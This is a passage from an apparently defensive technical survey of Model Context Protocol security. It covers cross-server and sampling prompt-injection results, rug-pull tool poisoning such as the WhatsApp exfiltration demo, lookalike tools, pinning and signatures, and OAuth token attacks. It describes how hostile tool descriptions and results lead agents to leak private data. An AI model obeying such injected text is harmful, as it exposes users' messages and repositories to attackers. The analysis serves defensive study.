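| Cross-server attacks | 19.7% | 61.3% | 8.7% |
| Sampling | no equivalent | 67.2% | 11.3% |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 12.4% |

Overall attack success doubled with MCP, and cross-server attacks succeeded about three times as often as without it. The overall baseline excludes sampling attacks, but this makes little difference. For the three types of attack tested both ways, the unweighted average success rate was 26.4% without MCP and 53.7% with it.

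With one compromised server, the attack success rate rose with the total number of servers, from 47.8% with one to 58.4% with two, 67.1% with three and 78.3% with five. In the five-server setup, the attack also compromised the operations of other servers 72.4% of the time. Sampling attacks succeeded in 58.3% of attempts against Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about 72% against each of the other two models. Depending on the model, 42% to 61% of sampling attacks extracted sensitive text from the context.

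It is less clear why MCP made such a difference. The paper attributes it to the lack of boundaries between servers and the mixing of their outputs in one context, but an agent that calls several tools directly usually mixes their outputs too. The paper also doesn't show what text the models received in each condition, so part of the gap may come from how the test software presented the results. The study is good evidence that agents using MCP were easy to mislead, but weaker evidence that the protocol caused the whole increase.

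The researchers also tried an easy fix. They added a sentence to the model's standing instructions that forbade it to pass data between servers without the user's confirmation, and cross-server attack success fell from 61.3% to 47.2%. Enforcing the separation in software worked better, but it had a price:

| Flow of information between servers | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 61.3% | 94.2% |
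| Allowed if the user approves | 31.7% | 87.4% |
| Blocked | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Blocking all flow between servers makes some ordinary requests impossible, such as reading a settings file through one server and then querying a database through another. Asking the user for approval seems to be the better tradeoff. Moving from no restriction to user approval lowers attack success by more than four percentage points for each point of task completion lost, while moving from approval to a complete block lowers it by less than one. These figures assume that users read the approval requests carefully, but according to the paper, people who see many requests may click "Allow" out of habit.

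### What AttestMCP adds

AttestMCP combines several protections:

- **Certificates.** An authority signs a statement of what a server may do, such as offer tools. Companies that make hosts would run these authorities and recognise one another's certificates.
- **Message authentication.** Every message carries an HMAC tied to the server's identity.
- **Nonces.** Each message also carries a timestamp and a nonce.
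- **Origin tags.** A sampling prompt carries a tag that names the server it came from.
- **Isolation.** By default, information may flow from one server to another only if the user approves.
- **Pinning.** Once a server has shown valid credentials, the client expects them on later connections and warns the user if they are missing.

The additions delay each message by a median of 8.3 milliseconds, or 2.4 when the client has already checked the server's certificate. A model typically takes 500 to 2,000 milliseconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

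Attack success fell from 52.8% to 12.4%, which the abstract attributes to capability attestation and message authentication. The HMAC used for message authentication is an unlikely cause. The hostile text in these tests arrived in content that a server had fetched, in a tool result or in a sampling prompt. A server with valid credentials sends all of these itself, so each message would carry a correct HMAC. Nonces stop only repeated messages, and pinning matters only if someone strips the credentials away, so neither would have blocked these attacks.

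Certificates, origin tags and isolation are more likely to explain the improvements. A certificate that doesn't list sampling as a capability can keep a server from using it. An origin tag lets the host treat a prompt as coming from the server instead of the user. Together, certificates and origin tags could explain most of the improvement against sampling attacks, and isolation could explain the improvement against cross-server attacks.

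The fall from 47.8% to 18.4% for hostile text in fetched content is harder to explain. Isolation would help if the attacker needed a second server to complete the attack, but according to the paper, AttestMCP doesn't address attacks within a single authorised server. The GitHub attack was one of these.

*Breaking the Protocol* reports no test in which the components were disabled one at a time, which would have settled the matter. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes this method, which runs each attack against the full system and then again with one component disabled. If the attack succeeds no more often the second time, the test provides no evidence that the component helps.

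*ACLE-MCP* (2026), another design that attests calls to MCP tools, does test its parts separately. The complete system blocked all 190 attacks it was meant to block. Without proof of who was sending a request, it accepted stolen tokens and another client's permissions, and without freshness checks it relied on outdated approvals. Cryptographic checks can solve these problems, which don't depend on how a model interprets text.

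Other details of the AttestMCP results call for caution. The paper says that isolation prompts the user by default, a setting that allowed 31.7% of cross-server attacks in its comparison. Yet it reports 8.7% for AttestMCP, the same figure as for blocking all flow. If AttestMCP was tested with that stricter setting, the lower attack rate came with a task completion rate of only 61.8%. The paper gives no task completion figure for AttestMCP as a whole. The overall figures also don't quite fit the rest of the table, because no single weighting of the four attack types gives both 52.8% before AttestMCP and 12.4% after.

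The researchers didn't test attacks designed to get around AttestMCP. They used models from 2024 and analysed a specification that they date to December 2024, before the protocol's July 2026 redesign.

Maloyan's doctoral thesis, *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (October 2026), acknowledges that the HMAC cannot stop calls caused by an injection. The thesis relies mainly on a permission table, which the January paper doesn't describe. The table lists the tools and arguments that a session may use. The software finalizes it before any untrusted text enters the context, and the model cannot extend it.

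A call that the table allows can still do harm. In the GitHub case, a table that permitted reading any repository and opening pull requests would have allowed the leak, while one limited to the public repository would have stopped it. Maloyan reports that a larger set of defenses, which also includes running the agent's code in an isolated environment, reduced average attack success from 53.7% to 12.4%. The thesis doesn't separate the effects of the individual defenses either.

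### How newer models perform

Models released since then are much harder to mislead. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attempts to inject instructions into agents based on 13 models. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and met a test of concealment. About 3% of attempts succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for the most robust model to 8.5% for the least. Robustness depended more on a model's family and training than on its capability.

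The companies' own tests give similar figures. *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (TechRepublic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks typed directly into the chat, but on 3.77% of those hidden in material an agent processes, such as emails, web pages and tool responses. Hidden attacks, the kind that matters most for MCP, were therefore roughly 75 times as likely to succeed.

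The Decoder reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 2.0% of cases and against Opus 4.8 in 5.5%. No attacker succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. In a later system card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of this kind.

These percentages are not directly comparable with the 52.8% from January because the attacks and the scoring differ. Results also vary with the setting. VentureBeat reports that an attack on the older Opus 4.6 failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6% without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

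Repetition matters because posting an issue or a comment costs an attacker almost nothing. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 0.5% chance of success, the rate for the best model in the competition, the chance that at least one succeeds passes one half at 139 attempts. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a model that resists one version of an attack will often resist similar ones. Even so, a low failure rate alone is a weak safeguard for an agent that reads thousands of strangers' messages.

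### Tracking where text came from

Another approach is to accept that the model will sometimes be misled and to limit what can happen next. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares such defences with the fix for SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form alters a database command. Filtering for malicious text didn't solve that problem, but keeping the text separate from the command did. A model's context doesn't allow such dependable separation, so these defences restrict the agent's actions instead.

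CaMeL separates the steps the agent will take from the data it handles. If a user asks the agent to send the weather to a colleague, CaMeL uses only that request to plan two steps, fetching the weather and then sending it to the colleague. The weather report can supply the text of the email but cannot add a step. Each value also carries a record of where it came from and who may read it, and ordinary software checks this record before every tool call.

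FIDES attaches two labels to data, one for how far to trust it and one for how confidential it is, and checks both when the agent acts. Progent applies a list of rules to each tool call and can run as a proxy in front of an existing agent, whereas CaMeL requires developers to rewrite theirs. RTBAS also uses labels but relies on a language model for some of its checks. The systems' creators report these results:

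| System | Effect on attacks | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | No successful injections within its threat model | 77% of tasks completed under attack, against 84% undefended; 2.82 times the input and 2.73 times the output tokens |
| Progent | From 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo; from 70.3% to 3.9% on another benchmark | No comparable figure |
| RTBAS | No comparable figure | About 2% loss of usefulness |

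Most of these figures come from fixed sets of attacks that predate the defences. Narisetty and colleagues warn that the same kind of test once made other defences look strong. Those defences worked on the model or the text it reads, for instance by training the model to refuse injected instructions. When researchers tailored attacks to twelve of them, most of the twelve failed more than 90% of the time.

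Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, and an attack written to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging but cover only one attack template and one weak model.

Every label-based system depends on someone applying the right labels. If a user pastes in a stranger's text, most designs treat it as the user's own words. The deployed version of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it.

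Message authentication can help here by protecting labels that record where text came from. *Agentic AI Defense* (2026) addresses instructions hidden in images. Its system labels text with its origin as it is decoded and binds the label with a keyed authentication code, so the label survives when one agent passes the data to another. A separate run-time check uses the label to block actions that the text is not allowed to trigger.

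### GitHub's integrity filter

GitHub applies this idea in Agentic Workflows. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that each piece of content gets a trust level based on who wrote it and whether a maintainer has approved it. Code that a maintainer has merged ranks highest, followed by content from owners, members and collaborators, then from other contributors, and finally from people with no history in the project. Whoever sets up a workflow chooses the minimum level. According to GitHub's documentation, the gateway removes everything below that level before the model receives the result and logs each removal.

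Underneath is a general method called decentralised information flow control. Each item x has a set of integrity tags I(x), which record how far to trust it, and a set of secrecy tags S(x), which record where it came from. An agent A has secrecy tags S(A) and a required set of integrity tags I(A). Two rules for reading and writing do most of the work:

- A may read x only if S(x) ⊆ S(A) and I(A) ⊆ I(x).
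- A may write to a destination d only if S(A) ⊆ S(d).

The full writing rule also checks integrity. In the original attack, the reading rule would have kept the stranger's issue away from an agent that accepts only approved content. The writing rule would have blocked the leak, because an agent cleared to read a private repository carries that repository's tag, which the public repository lacks.

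GitHub's filter enforces only integrity. It tracks secrecy tags but doesn't yet act on them, so it cannot prevent leaks between repositories. An agent that sorts incoming bug reports has to read what strangers write, so its owner must set the minimum integrity level low. If someone takes over a maintainer's account, the filter accepts whatever the intruder posts.

GitHub also limits the damage by running the agent in its own container behind a firewall and letting it reach MCP servers only through a gateway in a separate container (GitHub, *Under the hood*, 2026). Invariant Labs had proposed a stricter rule for its own case, under which an agent may use only one repository per session. That rule would have blocked the leak whatever the issue contained, but it also prevents legitimate work across several repositories.

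Aun and colleagues apply isolation inside the tool by running each call in fresh copies of it. Each copy receives only the data that its destination is allowed to receive. They detected no leaks in 153 attack runs, and calls that needed one copy took 10 to 49 milliseconds. The method defends against malicious code hidden in a tool, so an agent that reads hostile text still needs other protection.

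### Who should enforce the boundary

Maloyan and Namiot argue that the protocol has to change because fixing individual servers cannot create boundaries that the protocol never defined. None of the three hosts they examined showed where sampling prompts came from, and the specification didn't require them to. They want MCP to mandate capability attestation and origin tags and to require the user's consent before information flows between servers. The NSA agrees that the specification "falls short on key security and privacy protections".

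MCP's maintainers write in their documentation, as NSA quotes it, that "MCP itself cannot enforce these security principles at the protocol level". Invariant Labs reached the same conclusion from the GitHub case and called for protection in the agent system around the model.

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection*, tested seven clients against poisoned tool descriptions. Six used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, yet the outcomes differed. The software around the model therefore matters, which favours enforcement by the host. But five of the seven clients didn't check the descriptions that servers sent them, so relying on hosts has produced uneven protection.

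The host has to make the final decision to allow or block a call, because only the host has the user's request, the results from every server and the proposed call in one place. A specification can require the host to keep these separate, but a server cannot tell from a message whether the host has done so.

The protocol could still supply information that hosts lack. GitHub can tell whether a maintainer or a stranger wrote an issue, but a host that receives the issue as plain text may not be able to. If servers labeled authorship in a standard way, any host could apply a filter like GitHub's to the text they send. A malicious server could label its own text as trusted, so a host would have to trust the text no more than it trusts the server.

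## Tool descriptions that change after approval

A tool description specifies how software should call the tool. It also goes into the model's context, where it influences when the agent calls the tool and what it sends. Rewriting one sentence of the explanation may therefore change the agent's behavior, even though old calls still work and schema checks still pass. Such a change is harder to notice than a renamed argument, which makes old calls fail.

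A malicious tool description can do harm even if the tool never runs. Huang and colleagues explain that although tools execute on the server, the exploitation happens on the client side, in the model's reasoning.

### Hostile, altered and lookalike tools

Some tool descriptions are already malicious when the user installs the server, and a careful review at installation can catch this kind of tool poisoning. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) also describes "full schema poisoning", in which the attacker changes the structure of the tool definition, for instance by adding hidden parameters or harmful default values.

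Some tool descriptions are harmless when the user approves them but become malicious later, which security researchers call a rug pull. Reviewing the tool at installation doesn't help, because the hostile text isn't there yet. *MCP-38* includes a gradual form, in which a harmless tool becomes malicious through a series of small edits that aren't alarming individually.

Lookalike tools are a separate problem. Two servers can offer tools with the same or nearly the same name, and the user or the model may pick the wrong one even though neither description has changed.

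### The WhatsApp demonstration

Invariant Labs' *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025) demonstrated a rug pull. The researchers connected an agent to a trusted server for WhatsApp and to a second server that they controlled, which offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. The user saw a harmless description at installation and approved it.

From its second launch, the server returned a different description for the same tool. The new description contained instructions about sending WhatsApp messages. The agent followed them and sent the user's message history, through the genuine WhatsApp server, to a number the attacker had chosen. WhatsApp's encryption didn't prevent this because the agent had authorised access to the account.

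The agent never had to call the fact-of-the-day tool, because the tool's description was already in its context. For the same reason, running the second server in a sandbox would not have helped. The code editor Cursor asked the user to confirm the outgoing message, but the confirmation box showed only the harmless beginning, and the user had to scroll right to see the stolen text. Huang and colleagues describe the same sideways scrolling in the approval boxes of Claude Desktop and the coding tool Cline.

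Invariant Labs also tried placing instructions in an incoming WhatsApp message. That worked too, but was somewhat harder. The researchers suggest that models may give tool descriptions more authority than tool results.

Willison responded that clients should show users the initial descriptions and alert them to any change. Herkos' *Rug-pull after approval* describes a related flaw in Cursor, which tied a user's approval to the name of a server entry in its settings, so someone could replace the contents of an approved entry without triggering a new prompt. The security company Check Point reported the flaw in July 2025, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3 the same month.

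### One changed sentence

The description of `get_weather` reads "Get current weather information for a location". Suppose an update adds "Use the most precise location available." The tool still takes one text argument and still accepts "New York". But if the model has the user's street address, it may now send that instead, which would tell the server's operator where the user lives.

An operator might add the sentence to give better forecasts or to track people, and the wording would be the same either way.

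A client that stored a hash of the approved description can detect a change by hashing the new one, but this doesn't show whether the change is harmful. A publisher's signature fails verification if a gateway added the sentence, but remains valid if the publisher added it. A user who sees both versions side by side can refuse the new one, but has to realise that "precise location" may mean a home address.

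| What happened | Hash comparison | Publisher's signature | User who sees the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gateway added the sentence | Detects a change | Fails | Can spot the new sentence |
| An honest publisher added it | Detects a change | Valid | Has to judge the purpose |
| A hostile publisher added it | Detects a change | Valid | Has to judge the purpose |
| The sentence was there from the start | Has nothing to compare | Valid if the publisher wrote it | Can spot it at installation |
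| The server's code changed but the description didn't | Detects nothing | Valid | Has nothing to notice |

A publisher who turns hostile still signs validly.

### How often tools change, and how often they are hostile

Legitimate tools often change. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) found that 32.5% of the tools in its initial set had been modified in the latest versions and another 22.1% had been deprecated. A client that treated every change as an attack would therefore raise many false alarms.

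The official MCP registry, a public list of servers, provides broader but less direct evidence. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one version. Over the registry's first eleven months, 36.4% of them changed their registry description, and 370 servers moved to a different host while keeping their registered name. Most of these moves were probably routine, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover.

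Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed registry entries for 89 days and found that only about 3.3% of descriptions changed within 30 days. This is compatible with Kraishan's result because Kraishan counted only servers with several versions and followed them for longer, while Bharti included the many entries that never change. Both studies measured the registry's short summary, which is limited to 100 characters, and not the tool descriptions that servers send to clients.

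Overt poisoning seems to be rare in the official registry. Kraishan scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for hidden instructions in tool descriptions and found none. However, the scanner matched known patterns, so it would miss disguised instructions, and it extracted tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 code repositories. An earlier study of 1,899 open-source servers, cited by Huang and colleagues, reported tool poisoning in 5.5%. Different detection methods may explain much of the gap, since Kraishan's hand-checks showed that such scanners can greatly overcount some other weaknesses.

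Poisoned descriptions worked well against older models. MCPTox, a 2025 benchmark, ran 1,312 malicious test cases against 20 agents, using tools from 45 real servers. The highest attack success rate was 72.8%, against OpenAI's o1-mini. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest refusal rate, at less than 3%. These models are now well out of date, so the figures don't show how current models would respond.

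### Pinning a definition and asking again

Pinning protects against changes made after approval. When the user approves a tool, the client stores a hash of its definition. Each time the client fetches the tool list, it recomputes the hash. If the hash has changed, the client withholds the tool from the model until the user approves the new version. The client has to check the hash before the new text enters the context, because the WhatsApp attack only required the text to be there.

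The hash should cover everything in the definition that can affect the model or the host. The security scanner mcp-scan used to pin only the explanatory text, so it gave no warning when a tool gained new arguments. Its makers later removed the pinning feature. The hash should also include annotations, which are optional hints. For example, a server uses `readOnlyHint` to state that a tool changes nothing. A host may skip a confirmation prompt based on this hint, but Model Context Protocol (2026) points out that a server can claim a tool is read-only and delete files anyway.

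The specification doesn't require clients to ask for approval again when a tool's definition changes, and most don't appear to. *SchemaCaps* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) surveyed eight products in September 2026. The researchers could determine what six of them do when an approved tool starts to accept more inputs, and none of the six asked for approval again. VS Code links approvals to an identifier based on the tool's name, so an approval remains valid when the rest of the definition changes. The official Python and TypeScript development kits pass on the new definition without comparing it to the old one. Vercel's AI SDK can report any change, but only if a developer turns on the check. The documentation for Claude Desktop and Cursor doesn't cover this case.

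One reason for not asking is the number of questions. Ameur and colleagues measured this cost on 604 releases of 39 MCP servers. They compared four rules for when a client should ask again:

| The client asks again when | Questions | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Anything in the definition changes | 2,004 | Only changes outside the definition |
| The input schema changes | 1,197 | New explanatory text |
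| A schema change makes some old calls invalid | 617 | New powers that leave old calls valid |
| A schema change may give the agent new powers (SchemaCaps) | 645 | New explanatory text, and schema changes that only narrow a tool |

The last two rules ask nearly the same number of questions but about different changes. Let [S] be the set of calls that the old schema accepts and [S′] the set that the new one accepts. Software developers usually call an update compatible if

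[S] ⊆ [S′],

so that every old call still works. This condition says nothing about what the new schema adds. SchemaCaps looks at a set of arguments K that carry authority, such as a destination address or the program that will run a command. It allows an update without asking only if

π_K[S′] ⊆ π_K[S],

where π_K keeps the values of those arguments and discards the rest. In words, the update must not let the agent put any new value, or combination of values, in an argument that matters. By default, the rule treats every argument as one that matters, so a server can't avoid the check by giving a dangerous argument an innocent name.

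Version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added an optional argument to choose the shell, the program that interprets the command. All the old calls still worked, so a compatibility rule would have allowed the update. SchemaCaps would ask the user, because a policy written for one shell may not be safe for another. Of the 580 compatible schema changes in the study, 412 allowed some new input. The researchers judged that at least 76 added or widened an argument that carries authority, although most of these came from a few servers.

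SchemaCaps deliberately ignores changes to the explanatory text, so it would accept "Use the most precise location available" without the user's approval. It would also have accepted the new description in the WhatsApp attack. Under full pinning, 807 of the 2,004 approval questions concerned only descriptions or titles, and a poisoned update would be among these. Full pinning is therefore safer for servers that the user has little reason to trust. An organisation can reduce the burden by having one administrator review each change for everyone.

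### Signatures from the publisher

A pin shows that a definition changed but not who changed it. Bhatt, Narajala and Habler (2025), in *ETDI*, combine pinning with a publisher's signature. Under their proposal, the Enhanced Tool Definition Interface, the publisher signs the complete definition, including a version number and a list of the permissions the tool needs. The client then follows these steps:

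1. It checks the signature with the publisher's public key and rejects the tool if the check fails.
2. If the user has never approved the tool, it asks for approval.
3. If the version is the same as the approved one but the contents differ, it treats this as possible tampering and asks again.
4. If the version is newer, it asks again. If it is older, the client's policy decides whether to allow, warn or block.
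5. After approval, it stores the version, the permissions and a hash of the definition.

As in the MCPS draft, the client first needs a trustworthy record of each publisher's key.

Signatures work well against impersonation. In Bhatt and colleagues' example, an attacker copies a document scanner's name and description and claims to be the company that provides it. The attacker can't produce that company's signature, so a client that requires it will reject the copy.

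ETDI is weaker against dishonest publishers. In the paper's example, the publisher of a wallpaper tool changes the code on the server so that the tool also searches the user's documents, but leaves the definition at version 1.0. ETDI requires a new signed version for any change in function, but the client can't enforce that rule on a publisher who ignores it. The definition can include a hash of the server's technical interface, which would expose a change to that interface, but the wallpaper tool could search documents without changing it.

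Unlike MCP, the Agent2Agent protocol has a standard field for such signatures. An agent card can optionally carry signatures in the JSON Web Signature format, computed over the card's canonical form. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* still lists rug pulls as a serious threat to both protocols. As with a tool description, the signature check detects changes made by a gateway but not changes that the agent's operator makes and signs. A client that also pins the card would at least notice each new version.

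### Names and registries

Model Context Protocol (MCP) tool names need to be unique only within a single server. If two connected servers both offer a tool called `search`, the host has to tell them apart, and MCP recommends prefixing each name with a server identifier. The identifier should be a label that the user or host assigns, tied to the server's address, rather than the name the server reports for itself, because another server can report the same name.

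According to the NSA, some systems look up tool names automatically in public registries or among local programs. Where tools lack unique identifiers, attackers have used matching names to make these systems load the wrong code. The agency adds that clients often cannot specify exactly which tool they mean.

Prefixes prevent two tools from having the same full name, but they don't stop a model from choosing a lookalike based on its description. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this with tools that copied a genuine tool's description but behaved differently. If k copies compete with the original, a method that uses only descriptions can do no better than chance, 1/(k + 1). With eight copies, the best description-based method tested chose the right tool about 11% of the time, as predicted.

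A registry could keep an independent record of each tool definition, which clients could compare with what the server sends. The official registry can't do this yet. It records each server's summary, software packages and network address, but Kraishan found no tool definitions in any of its 72,606 version records. Kraishan recommends that the registry keep versions of tool definitions, publish the differences between them in machine-readable form, and require users' consent when a server moves to a new host. Until then, clients can pin the host and software package themselves.

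Companies can run private registries that list only the servers they have approved. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends such lists, along with signed server code and regular reviews. Bharti's results suggest the reviews should also cover servers that have rarely changed, because rechecking the 5% of servers with the most past changes would catch only about a fifth of new description changes among servers already on record. Bharti recommends checking again whenever a description's hash changes and periodically checking the whole list.

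### Change notifications and cached tool lists

A client can detect a new description only when it fetches the tool list again. Under the July 2026 revision, it can request change notifications by opening a `subscriptions/listen` stream with `toolsListChanged` set to true. A server that offers this feature should then send `notifications/tools/list_changed` when its list changes. The notification doesn't include the changes, so the client has to fetch the new list and compare it with the old one. A hostile server can change a description without sending the notification.

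Under the revision, a tool list also must not vary from one connection to the next. It may still change over time, and it may depend on the access token, so that each user sees only the tools they are allowed to use. Because two users can legitimately have different lists, a client should keep a separate record of what it approved for each account. Servers should return tools in a consistent order, which makes lists easier to compare, although order doesn't matter if the client hashes each tool separately.

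The revision's new `ttlMs` field holds the five-minute caching hint on the weather server's tool list. If a change notification arrives before the five minutes are up, the client should immediately treat its copy as out of date. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) calls the value a hint, not a guarantee, because the server may change its tools before the time is up. A client may also keep using an old list if it fails to fetch a new one.

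While a cached tool list is fresh, the model keeps seeing the same descriptions, but once the cache expires, the client fetches whatever the server now offers. Unless the client compares the new list with the old one, a changed description enters the model's context as easily as it would without caching. A long cache lifetime can also do harm, because if a publisher discovers and removes a hostile sentence, clients may keep showing it to their models until the cache expires. In *TTL for List Results*, the proposal that introduced the cache-lifetime field, McCaffrey (2026) notes that a malicious server could set an excessively long lifetime, but considers the risk minimal because clients can ignore the hint.

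The second field, `cacheScope`, controls sharing. If its value is "private", a cache may reuse the list only for the same authorisation, so each access token needs its own copy. If it is "public", a gateway may store one copy and serve it to all its users, whatever their access tokens. A server that marks a personalised list as public by mistake could reveal one user's tools to another. Sharing also means that one poisoned list can reach everyone behind the gateway, although the gateway is a convenient place to compare hashes once for all of them. By default, the official Python development kit marks every list as private and immediately out of date, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*.

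### When only the behaviour changes

None of these checks detects a server that changes what a tool does without changing its description. Chen and colleagues repeatedly tested 59 tools from 16 published MCP servers over eleven weeks. Seven of the tools began to give different responses, even though the researchers had kept each server at the same version.

ProbeID identifies a tool by its responses. When an organisation approves a tool, the system records its responses to a set of test calls. Later it repeats a secret random selection of those calls, removes details that normally vary, such as timestamps, and compares the new responses with the old. If they differ too much, it does not select the tool. In the test with eight copies, ProbeID picked the genuine tool 95.6% of the time. In a test with a working agent, it reduced the number of tasks affected by altered tools from 15 to 9 out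 of 16.

Detection depends heavily on the choice of test calls. Among the remaining failures, two altered tools gave the recorded answers to every stored test and so always passed. The mathematical guarantees don't cover tools whose answers depend on earlier calls. Tools that return live data are also hard to check, since a weather report can change by the hour without anything being wrong. ProbeID also can't detect a server that answers every question correctly but secretly sends a copy of the user's address to someone else, because its responses stay the same.

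## Access tokens and which server they are for

A server uses access tokens to decide whose calls to accept, whereas hashes and signatures help a client evaluate what a server offers. A weather service may answer anyone, but a calendar server must determine whose calendar to open and whether that person agreed.

### How a client gets a token

For remote servers, MCP uses OAuth, the system behind the web pages that ask "Allow this app to access your account?" OAuth lets a user give an application limited access to an account without giving it the password. Four parties take part:

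- The user owns the account.
- The client is the application that wants access, in this case the MCP client inside the host.
- The resource server holds the data. In MCP, this is the MCP server.
- The authorization server asks the user for permission and issues tokens. The MCP server's operator may run it, or may rely on another company.

The Agentic AI Foundation compares the authorization server to a passport office and the MCP server to a bouncer who checks the passport and applies the house rules.

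Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange. For a calendar server, it runs roughly as follows:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and points to a document that lists its authorization servers.
2. The client chooses an authorization server and fetches its metadata, a file that lists its addresses and features.
3. The client opens the user's browser at the authorization server. The user signs in and sees the permissions that the client wants. OAuth calls these scopes, and `files:read` is a typical one.
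4. If the user agrees, the authorization server redirects the browser to an address that belongs to the client and adds an authorization code.
5. The client sends the code straight to the authorization server and gets an access token in return.
6. The client attaches the token to every later request.

The code is an intermediate step because redirect addresses can end up in browser histories and logs. The token never passes through the browser.

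Authorization is optional in MCP, and local servers that use stdio should take credentials from their environment instead of following these steps.

### One client, many authorization servers

A traditional web application often uses a single authorization server that its developers chose in advance. In MCP, one host connects to many servers, each of which may use a different authorization server, and the client often learns about them only at run time. *MCP's Auth Hardening*, from the security company Tigera, traces many of the protocol's authorization bugs to this difference. The July revision applied existing OAuth protections to MCP, which needs them more than a traditional web application does. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) stresses that the revision introduced no new authorization concepts.

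A client also needs an identifier that the authorization server recognises. A developer can arrange one in advance, but that doesn't work when a client connects to a server for the first time. Earlier versions of MCP relied on Dynamic Client Registration, in which the client asks for an identifier and receives one. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, 2026) tested 119 live servers that use OAuth and found at least one flaw in each, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic registration affected 96.6% of the servers. Many of the 325 flaws could leak sensitive information or let an attacker take over an account, although a count of flaws doesn't measure how often attackers have exploited them.

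The July 2026 revision deprecated dynamic registration two months after Zhou's study. Existing servers may keep it for some time, because Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires at least twelve months between deprecation and removal.

The preferred replacement is the Client ID Metadata Document. The client's developer publishes a small file at an HTTPS address, which becomes the client's identifier. The file gives the client's name and the addresses where an authorization server may send codes. Hosting the file proves control of a web domain but can't identify a program on the user's computer, so a malicious local program could claim to be a well-known client. Authorization servers must therefore show the user the host name that will receive the code.

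Run-time discovery is also risky because the client fetches addresses that an unknown server supplies. A malicious server could list an address inside the client's network, such as one where cloud machines get their credentials. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises clients to require HTTPS, block private network addresses and apply the same checks to redirects.

### Audience: where a token works

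Suppose a company's calendar server and an outside weather server both accept tokens from the same authorization server. If one token worked at both, the weather server's operator could take the token from a weather request and use it to read the user's calendar.

A token's audience is the server for which the authorization server issued it. The client specifies the audience with the `resource` parameter from RFC 8707, an existing OAuth standard. It includes this parameter, with a value such as `https://mcp.example.com`, both when it sends the user to the authorization server and when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The authorization server can then write that address into the token. A calendar server, for example, must check the audience and reject a token meant for a weather server.

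MCP has required the `resource` parameter since the June 2025 revision, and clients must send it even to authorization servers that don't support it. If an authorization server ignores the parameter, the only safeguard is the MCP server's own check of the token. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* requires the MCP server to reject any token it can't confirm was issued for it.

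### PKCE: who can use a code

An attacker who copies an authorization code from a redirect could try to exchange it for a token. Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE) ties the code to the client that started the process. Before opening the browser, the client generates a secret random value v and computes

c = SHA-256(v).

The client includes c, the hash of a secret v, when it redirects the user to the authorization server. It sends v only later, when it exchanges the authorization code for a token. The server then hashes v and issues the token only if the result matches c. An attacker who sees the code and c still can't feasibly work out v.

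This works only if the authorization server makes the comparison, and a client can't tell from a successful exchange whether it did. MCP therefore requires clients to check the authorization server's metadata for the `code_challenge_methods_supported` field and to refuse to proceed if it is missing. This rule also locks users out of a service whose authorization server supports PKCE but doesn't advertise it.

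### Issuer: which authorization server replied

PKCE doesn't help if the client sends the code to the wrong authorization server. In a mix-up attack, an attacker who controls one authorization server tricks the client into sending them a code issued by another. OAuth specialists have known about this attack since 2016. Lauber, a Microsoft product manager who led the working group on the problem, argues in *Mix Up Attacks in MCP* that MCP is more exposed than most systems because its clients deal with more authorization servers and often don't know in advance which ones they will encounter.

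Take two authorization servers, `https://honest.example` and `https://attacker.example`. A calendar server's metadata lists both, perhaps because an intruder added the second under a lookalike name, and the user picks the wrong one. With the issuer check from RFC 9207, the exchange goes like this:

1. The client fetches the attacker's metadata and records `https://attacker.example` as the issuer it expects.
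2. The client opens the browser at the attacker's server, which immediately redirects it to the honest one. The request looks as if it came from the client.
3. The user sees a genuine approval page and agrees.
4. The honest server sends a code to the client's usual address, together with an `iss` parameter that contains `https://honest.example`.
5. The client compares the two issuers. They differ, so it rejects the response and stops without sending the code anywhere.

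Without the check, the client would send the code and the PKCE secret v to `attacker.example`, where it started the authorization flow, and the attacker could exchange them for a token. The `resource` parameter wouldn't help either, because the attacker's server handles the client's requests before they reach the honest server. The attacker can also pass a working token back to the client. The attack then goes unnoticed, because the user sees the right calendar and the honest server has dealt with a client it recognises.

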